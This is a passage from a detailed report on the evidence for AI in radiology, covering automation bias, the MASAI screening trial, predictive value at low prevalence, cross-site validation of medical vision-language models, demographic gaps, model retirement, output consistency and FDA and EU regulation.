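| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did somewhat better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced were right less than half the time. The suggestions were stand-alone and tested in a laboratory, where mistakes harm nobody, so radiologists may be more careful with real patients.

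The chest CT pilot ran a similar test with full draft reports. The researchers inserted one to three errors into the drafts for half of the cases and found no significant difference in clinically significant errors between reports written with and without drafts. This is mildly reassuring, but a study with three readers and 20 scans could easily have missed a real effect.

The Chinese trial contains a possible sign of automation bias. Trainees with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for trainees without them. Both groups read images from the same 296 patients, so the difference is about 48 people. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave trainees the confidence to turn a phrase such as "possible bilateral bronchitis" into a definite diagnosis. That would be an improvement if the patients had pneumonia, but if they didn't, the drafts led to unnecessary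 antibiotics and hid uncertainty that the treating doctor needed to know about. A CT scan or a follow-up visit could have shown which group was closer to the truth, but the trial used the signed report as its reference standard.

Radiologists also reject correct advice. Respiratory Therapy describes a study at Northwell Health, a US hospital network, where radiologists read 32,501 CT scans for blood clots in the lungs with a single-task system from Aidoc. DOTmed reports results from what appears to be the same study. When the system flagged a clot and the radiologist disagreed, specialists who reviewed the scans sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of cases. In the other 14.4%, the radiologist had missed a real clot. Across all disagreements, the radiologists were right 88.7% of the time, so they would have done worse by always following the system.

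This design cannot detect automation bias because the specialists reviewed only the scans on which the radiologist and the system disagreed. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm, or misses a clot because the system did not flag it, agrees with the system, so the specialists did not review those scans.

Drafts probably make this second kind of error more likely than flags do. A radiologist can check a wrong flag by looking at the spot it marks, but nothing in a draft shows where a finding was left out, and the rest of the text may give the impression that someone has already searched the whole film. Omissions were also common in the models' reports in the Seoul emergency study.

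One possible remedy is for radiologists to look at the image before they see the model's output. University Hospitals of Leicester in England is planning a trial that will track clinicians' eye movements as they read chest X-rays, with AI output shown either before or after their own first look, according to Tundra Space's *AI Timing in Chest X-ray Interpretation Using Eye-Tracking*. Looking first may preserve an independent opinion, but it could reduce the time that a draft saves.

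### Uneven gains

The saving at Northwestern averaged 15.5% but varied widely between radiologists, and Physics World reports that some gained as much as 40%. The overall result stayed significant when the researchers left out each radiologist in turn, so it did not depend on any one person.

It is hard to predict which radiologists will benefit from AI help. In a 2024 study by Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the predictions of a single-task classifier. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would do better with help, and lower-scoring radiologists did not consistently gain more. The classifier's wrong predictions made the radiologists' results worse.

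The narrower spread of quality scores in the Chinese trial seems to suggest the opposite, that weaker readers gain most. But the spread may have narrowed because trainees' worst reports improved, even if the weakest trainees didn't gain most. The trial also tested drafts only on trainees, so it doesn't show how they affect certified radiologists. A hospital would have to measure each radiologist's performance with and without a model to learn how it affects its own staff.

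### A large randomised trial of a single-task system

The evidence from breast screening is much stronger. *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening* (Milch and Lee, 2025) describes the main aims of AI there as finding more cancers and calling back fewer women for further tests. MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested whether a single-task system for mammograms could do this safely. Between 2021 and 2022, it randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

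In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see areas the system had marked as suspicious.

| Outcome | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
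|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The trial's main outcome, reported in 2026, was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next and include cancers that the screening missed. The rate in the AI-supported group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval was below 1.2, the limit the researchers had set in advance, so AI-supported screening passed the non-inferiority test. It also required 44% fewer readings.

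The MASAI trial is stronger evidence than the drafting studies for three reasons. It assigned women to a reading method at random, so neither the radiologists nor the company could steer easy cases towards the system. Its main outcome did not depend on anyone's opinion of a report. It also tested how radiologists worked with the system's marks, so the result already includes any automation bias. But the trial took place in one country with one product and did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers it found may never have harmed the women who had them.

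No large multimodal model seems to have a comparable trial yet. The trial of Janus-Pro-CXR comes closest because it assigned readers randomly, but every patient had readings both with and without the model, as well as a senior radiologist's review. The trial therefore could not show whether patients fare better when their radiologist uses the model.

Such a trial would have to be very large. At Northwestern, 33 of 97,651 X-rays, or about one in 3,000, showed a collapsed lung that was urgent and unexpected by the study's definition. A trial with 100 such patients in each group would need nearly 600,000 X-rays. Broader outcomes, such as any delay in treatment, would be more common, so a trial of them would need fewer patients, but researchers would have to follow those patients after the radiology report.

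The studies now under way are more modest. AI-REPORT, which is recruiting, will have certified radiologists report complex chest CT scans, some from a complete AI draft and some from scratch, to see whether drafts save time without lowering quality (DataLookout, *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)*). DOUBLE-ACE will compare chest CT reporting at several hospitals before and after they introduce an AI assistant (DataLookout, *AI-Assisted Chest-CT Reporting for Enhanced Speed and Quality (The DOUBLE-ACE Study)*), but it is observational, so it will have the same weakness as the Northwestern study. There is even less evidence for ultrasound. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, concludes that nobody has yet shown that language models reduce errors, speed up reporting or improve patients' outcomes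 when they help write ultrasound reports.

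## Why might a test result not hold in a hospital?

Every score in the studies above comes from testing one version of a model on one group of patients with one kind of question. A hospital's patients and scanners will be different, and the company may have replaced that version by the time doctors use the model.

### The same model with fewer ill patients

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a condition, and researchers test it on 1,000 patients, half of whom have the condition. It correctly flags 450 of the 500 ill patients and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 90% of its flags are right. In a clinic where only 2% of patients have the condition, 20 of every 1,000 patients are ill. The model correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so only 18 of its 116 flags, about 16%, are right, although its sensitivity and specificity have not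 changed.

This share is the precision, which doctors call the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

| Prevalence | True alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
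| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 1% | over 99.9% |

Many detection studies use equal numbers of films with and without the condition, because this gives precise estimates of both sensitivity and specificity. The share of alarms that are correct will be much lower on a ward where few patients have the condition. For half of its alarms to be correct at a prevalence of 2%, the model in the example would need a specificity of about 98%.

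Some findings are much rarer than that. At Northwestern, 33 of 97,651 X-rays showed a collapsed lung that was urgent and unexpected. A model with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have flagged about 30 of them, plus roughly 9,760 other X-rays. Northwestern's software flagged 78, so its specificity must have been above 99.9%. Few of the general-purpose models tested on X-rays have come near that specificity without missing most of the disease.

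Sensitivity can also change with the patients. A clinic that sees people early will have more small collapses and faint shadows than a hospital that receives them by ambulance. In the Taipei study, ChatGPT-5 was far less likely to detect small collapses than large ones.

### Moving to another hospital

Scanner manufacturers process images differently, and hospitals choose their own radiation doses, slice thicknesses and contrast settings. Staff in intensive care often take chest X-rays at the bedside with a portable machine, from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than it does on a standard film. Intensive-care patients are also likely to have several conditions at once, and tubes and wires across the image.

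A model can learn to rely on such details. Some of the "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung) films in ChestX-ray14, a large public collection, show patients who had already been treated and still had a drain in the chest. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of Lingshu, a general medical model. Its AUC for detecting the pneumothorax films was 0.79, but fell to 0.60 when the only positive films were those without a visible drain. The classifier was evidently relying partly on the drain, which a patient who walks into an emergency department with an undiagnosed collapse doesn't have. The drain-free set had only 92 films, though. The AUC was also 0.85 on a second collection in which radiologists had outlined each collapse, so Lingshu had learned something about the collapse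 itself too.

*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed external validation of large multimodal models on X-rays. The researchers asked MedGemma 4B, CheXagent 8B (a chest X-ray model) and LLaVA-Med 7B about six findings in three public image collections, and got more than 345,000 answers.

| Collection | Patients | X-ray studies | Prevalence of the six findings |
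|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | US intensive care | 3,066 | 19% to 97% |
| OpenI | US outpatients | 3,851 | 0.4% to 9.7% |
| PadChest | Spanish regional hospital | 4,998 | 0.1% to 9.3% |

MedGemma had the largest gap. Based on its agreement with the labels at the other two sites, the intensive-care unit would have expected 97.0% agreement, but the actual figure was 60.2%. Prevalence explains much of the gap, because few patients at the other two sites had any of the findings. MedGemma answered "absent" to all 21,862 scorable questions about the Spanish films, so its agreement there could be high even if it missed every patient who had one of the six findings.

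CheXagent also did much worse on films from Spain. It missed between 8% and 44% of cases on the intensive-care films, depending on the finding, but on the Spanish films it missed every case of five findings and 89% of the enlarged hearts. Its confidence scores still ranked the Spanish films with an AUC of 0.69, so the images were at least partly readable.

Some of these differences probably come from the labels. Each collection used different software to extract them from reports, and a reader who checked 150 studies agreed with the labels only moderately (kappa 0.50). The MIMIC-CXR software also left many findings unlabelled, and dropping those cases raised the measured prevalence. But labels can't explain all the differences. MedGemma and CheXagent were tested on the same images with the same labels, yet of the 17 differences between sites in false-alarm rates that were significant for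 at least one model, only six were significant for both.

The form of the question also affected the results. Yu and colleagues first asked the models for a statement about each finding, then asked a separate yes-or-no question about each one. LLaVA-Med reported no findings in the first format and every finding in the second. The accuracy of the other two models fell by 3.0 and 11.4 points. A hospital that tests a model in a chat window therefore can't assume the results will hold when staff use it through a form with tick boxes.

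One remedy is for the hospital to check a few hundred of the model's answers against its own labels. With 200 local labels from the intensive-care collection, a simple method estimated how often MedGemma would agree with the labels to within 8 points on average. Assuming one average rate for everything was off by 37 points. For each finding and each answer ("present" or "absent"), the method computes

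estimated agreement = (y + α) / (n + α + β),

where y is the number of correct local answers out of n, and α and β act like answers already seen elsewhere. If α = 8 and β = 2, and the model gets 1 of 5 local answers right, the estimate is 9/15, or 60%. If it gets 10 of 50 right, the estimate falls to 18/60, or 30%, because the local evidence now outweighs the earlier figure. The method's 95% intervals contained the true count only 87% of the time, so its estimates are approximate.

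A large international study of prostate MRI measured how changing sites affected decisions about patients. It tested PI-CAI-2B, a single-task system for prostate cancer, so its results don't carry over directly to large multimodal models. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the developers trained the system on 18,471 scans and tested it on three outside groups of 390 to 1,108 patients. Its AUC was similar in all three (0.84, 0.86 and 0.89), but its effect on biopsies differed between the two screening groups. In one, at a threshold set for high specificity, the system found 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists working without AI but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the other, at a threshold set the same way, it cut unnecessary biopsies by over 19% and found a similar number of important cancers. A hospital that knew only the AUC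 could not have predicted which result it would get. The researchers called for local validation and continued monitoring.

The size of the loss varies among other single-task systems and classifiers. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* found that AUCs for predicting cancer fell by an average of 0.12 on data from outside the original hospital. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* found drops of only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points for chest X-ray classifiers moved between American collections. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a small review, found that all six models did worse on outside data, often with the largest losses in specificity. The chest CT models described earlier lost 6 to 10 points. A hospital should expect some loss, but it cannot reliably know how much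 without testing the model on its own scans.

### Differences between patient groups

One of the six models in that review was a fracture detector trained on younger patients. Its specificity fell sharply in an older group, presumably because older bones have more wear and healed injuries that can look like new fractures.

A model can also seem worse for one group only because that group has more disease or a different mix of diseases. Kale and Bajwa avoided this by asking five open models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about the same seven findings in men and women and in three age bands. Half of the X-rays in each group showed the finding. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no gap by sex or age. But three of the five models were right on only 50% to 53% of the questions, and a model that answers "no" for nearly everybody would score about 50% in every group. The test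 had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about five points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one, and it did not cover race.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that a chest X-ray classifier, an older kind of system, performed unequally across patient groups. It measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. The gap between groups was 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race. The classifier's internal signals could predict a patient's race with an AUC of 0.77, although it wasn't trained to do so. Radiologists can't tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, so the paper attributes the racial gap to the data or the algorithm.

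Evidence on large multimodal models is thinner, but it suggests they can have similar problems. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) put example images with their diagnoses in the prompt, a common way to improve a model's answers. The models' answers were influenced by how often each demographic group was ill in the examples. If most of the examples from women showed a collapsed lung, for instance, a model could become more likely to report one in the next woman. Performance still differed between groups after the researchers accounted for this. *FairLLaVA* (2026) shows cases in which LLaVA-Rad, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, named an important condition in a patient from one group and omitted it in a patient from another. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. In *Hearsay* (2026), models given no image still made diagnoses, which varied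 with the age, sex or other personal details in the text.

A hospital would need a large test to check whether a model is less accurate for some groups of its own patients. If a model finds the disease in 80% of ill patients in one group and 70% in another, researchers need roughly 300 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital that sees few patients from a minority group might take years to collect that many.

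### When the tested model is no longer available

Most of the general-purpose models in these studies run on their makers' computers, and the makers withdraw old versions. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues searched the abstracts of biomedical papers from 2022 to early 2026 and found 8,931 uses of the 50 most common language models. In 42% of these uses, the company had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The analysis covers all of biomedicine, but its list of retirement dates, compiled in July 2026, includes several models from the radiology studies.

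| Model | Radiology test | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Japanese board examination, spring 2025 | 19 February 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | RadM-Bench, published August 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Japanese board examination, spring 2025 | 20 October 2026 (scheduled) |
| GPT-5 | Radiology's Last Exam, September 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score with key images in RadM-Bench's table, but Google had already retired it when the paper appeared. Companies can also change a model without changing its name, and Wolfrath and colleagues could not count such updates. Open-weight models avoid this problem because a hospital can keep its own copy, as Yu and colleagues did, recording the exact release of each model they tested.

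A replacement model may do better on average and still fail on a finding that the old model handled well. Kale and Bajwa's results show how different closely related models can be. The developers of Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision both started from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL and gave it further medical training. On 432 X-rays with a collapsed lung, Lingshu found 67% of the collapses and HuatuoGPT-Vision found none, although it detected 64% of infiltrates (hazy areas in the lung). Making the model bigger didn't solve the problem. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger found only 4% of the collapses, while a larger version of MedGemma raised the rate from 38% to 57%. A hospital would therefore have to repeat its tests for each finding whenever the model changes.

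Even a model that hasn't changed may give different answers to the same question. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, and the user may not see the settings that control the amount of randomness. Güzel and colleagues ran the same chest X-rays through each of three models three times and measured agreement between runs with kappa.

| Device on the X-ray | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
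|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Feeding tube | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Central line | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

If a model reports a feeding tube on half of the films, a kappa of 0.20 means two runs agree on 60% of them, so a nurse who submitted the same film twice would get a different answer four times in ten.

How consistently models read the same image varies a lot between tasks. In *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones* (small calcified lumps inside teeth), ChatGPT gave the same answer in every repetition on 62.5% of the dental X-rays and Gemini on 37.5%. But in *Assessing diagnostic performance of multimodal AI and human experts*, ChatGPT, Grok and Manus read jaw X-rays twice, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.94 for agreement between each model's two readings.

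Running a model several times and taking the most common answer helps only some models. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tested this on 94 cases. With ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 49% to 55%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 74% to 73%, a difference of one case. Repeated runs remove random mistakes, but not those the model makes nearly every time.

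Consistent answers don't prove that a model reads images well, because a model can give the same answer every time without using the image. In *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), researchers reworded questions about chest X-rays and counted how often the answers changed. Of the five model configurations they tested, those that changed their answers least also most often gave the same answer when they removed the image.

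### Patients who upload their own scans

Patients can now often read their results before a doctor explains them. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) says patients see nearly half of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, which found that 19% of US adults used AI chatbots to interpret laboratory results or other medical tests.

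These figures mostly concern reports rather than scans. Interpreting a scan that a patient uploads is much harder for a chatbot than explaining a radiologist's written findings in plainer words. Patients may also photograph one slice on a screen, so the chatbot gets a single contrast setting and none of the rest of the scan.

Radiology's Last Exam was partly an attempt to imitate this situation, and GPT-5 got 30% of its cases right in September 2025. Those cases were chosen to be hard, and models can do better on simpler problems. AuntMinnie's *LLMs excel at scoliosis detection on spine x-rays* describes a test of five public models, including ChatGPT-4o and Grok 4, on 171 spine X-rays and 200 MRI slices. The researchers saw promise for educating patients with simple spine conditions, but wanted substantial improvements in accuracy and confidence measures before patients used the models widely.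 MedBound Times' *AI Chatbots Not Built for Diagnosis, Study Warns* reports critical errors when five chatbots interpreted a single CT image of a stroke, but one image can't show how often such errors happen.

People who upload a scan out of worry or curiosity are probably healthier on average than the patients in a test set, so a larger share of the alarms they receive will be false. In one study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a lesion on 96% of the normal bone X-rays. A healthy person who got that answer at home might spend days worrying about cancer. A false "normal" could do more harm if it leads someone to cancel an appointment.

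A radiologist can catch either mistake, but a patient at home usually can't. The seven public systems in ClinEdge expressed no doubt in any of their failing answers. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* covers a study that checked whether models said they were not licensed medical professionals when asked questions such as "What does my chest x-ray mean?" The study used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, asking about each three times, and the headline gives its main finding. A warning might make a patient more likely to ask a doctor, though it wouldn't make the diagnosis more accurate. These studies scored the models' answers but did not follow what patients did after reading them.

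### What regulators clear

The FDA clears or approves a device for a stated use, such as flagging a suspected collapsed lung on an adult's chest X-ray so that a radiologist reads it sooner. It does not certify that a product reads scans as well as a radiologist. In the common 510(k) route, the company has to show that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. To market the same software for finding lung nodules, the company would have to show that it works for that use too.

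Some cleared products now contain a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to narrower tasks. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which finds and marks suspected abnormalities such as nodules and collapsed lungs. It is reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products of this kind (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes its use as computer-aided detection, or marking places for a doctor to check. That is a single-task use in the sense used here, though the underlying model may be capable of more.

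The main regulatory news of 2026 for products that draft whole reports was a series of "breakthrough" designations, which do not allow a company to sell the product.

| Product | FDA status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Cleared, September 2026 | Marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays |
| Aidoc's abdominal CT tool | Cleared | Moves urgent scans up the reading list |
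| Cognita CXR | Breakthrough designation, March 2026 | Drafts chest X-ray reports |
| Aidoc First Read | Breakthrough designation, June 2026 | Drafts chest X-ray reports |
| Harrison.ai's draft reporting software | Breakthrough designation, November 2026 | Drafts reports using earlier scans and the patient's history |

According to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, Cognita CXR is reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation. Aidoc's two products share an architecture, as AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* notes, but the clearance covers only the one that sorts scans. First Read is meant to cover more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*,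 and the model could miss or invent any of them.

Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, describes its drafting software as investigational and adds that only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorisation. It also reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study and contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The 63% figure comes from the company's internal tests, and it does not measure false findings in the drafts or how many of the missed abnormalities a radiologist would accept after reading the draft.

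Software that drafts radiology reports is harder to regulate than software that detects a single finding. Regulators can test a pneumothorax detector on films with known answers and calculate its sensitivity and specificity, but a draft report can be wrong in many different ways. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, writes that generative AI is challenging traditional ways of validating and regulating devices.

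In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, which covers stated uses. Approvals in one region don't carry over to another. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2026) reports that Qure.ai, which makes X-ray and CT software, has 26 cleared uses in the United States and more than 65 certified uses in Europe. According to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai updates radiology foundation model*, Harrison.ai is seeking clearance in both regions for Harrison.Rad 1.5, which is available only for research until it is cleared.

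The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including rules on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month. Medical imaging software should fall under the later date, which applies to AI in products that already need safety certification. Until then, the medical device rules still apply, but hospitals can't rely on the AI Act's extra requirements.

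### What a study should report

Readers can judge whether a result might apply to their hospital only if the paper gives enough detail. Three reporting checklists cover most of the problems described here. STARD-AI is for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition, TRIPOD-LLM for studies that use language models, and DECIDE-AI for the first small trials in which doctors use a system with real patients.

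| Problem | What the paper should state | Most relevant checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Different prevalence | How the researchers chose the patients, and how many had the condition | STARD-AI |
| Different site or patient group | Hospitals, scanners, and results by age, sex and race | STARD-AI |
| Changed or withdrawn model | Exact version, dates of the test, full prompts and settings | TRIPOD-LLM |
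| Doctors who use the output differently | Who used the system, how they used it, and the errors that followed | DECIDE-AI |

Wolfrath and colleagues write that adherence to such checklists "remains inconsistent", but they do not give the share of studies that comply. They had to exclude papers from their own data when the abstracts named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because those names don't identify the model tested, though the full papers may have been more specific. Tests through ordinary chat websites have a similar weakness, because the company decides which version and settings a visitor gets and can change them at any time.

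Hospitals would still need local tests even if reporting improved. Yu and colleagues point out that the existing guidance covers what researchers should disclose, but not how a hospital can estimate the reliability of a model it did not build. A paper could meet every item on all three checklists and still describe a model that misses most collapsed lungs at another hospital.
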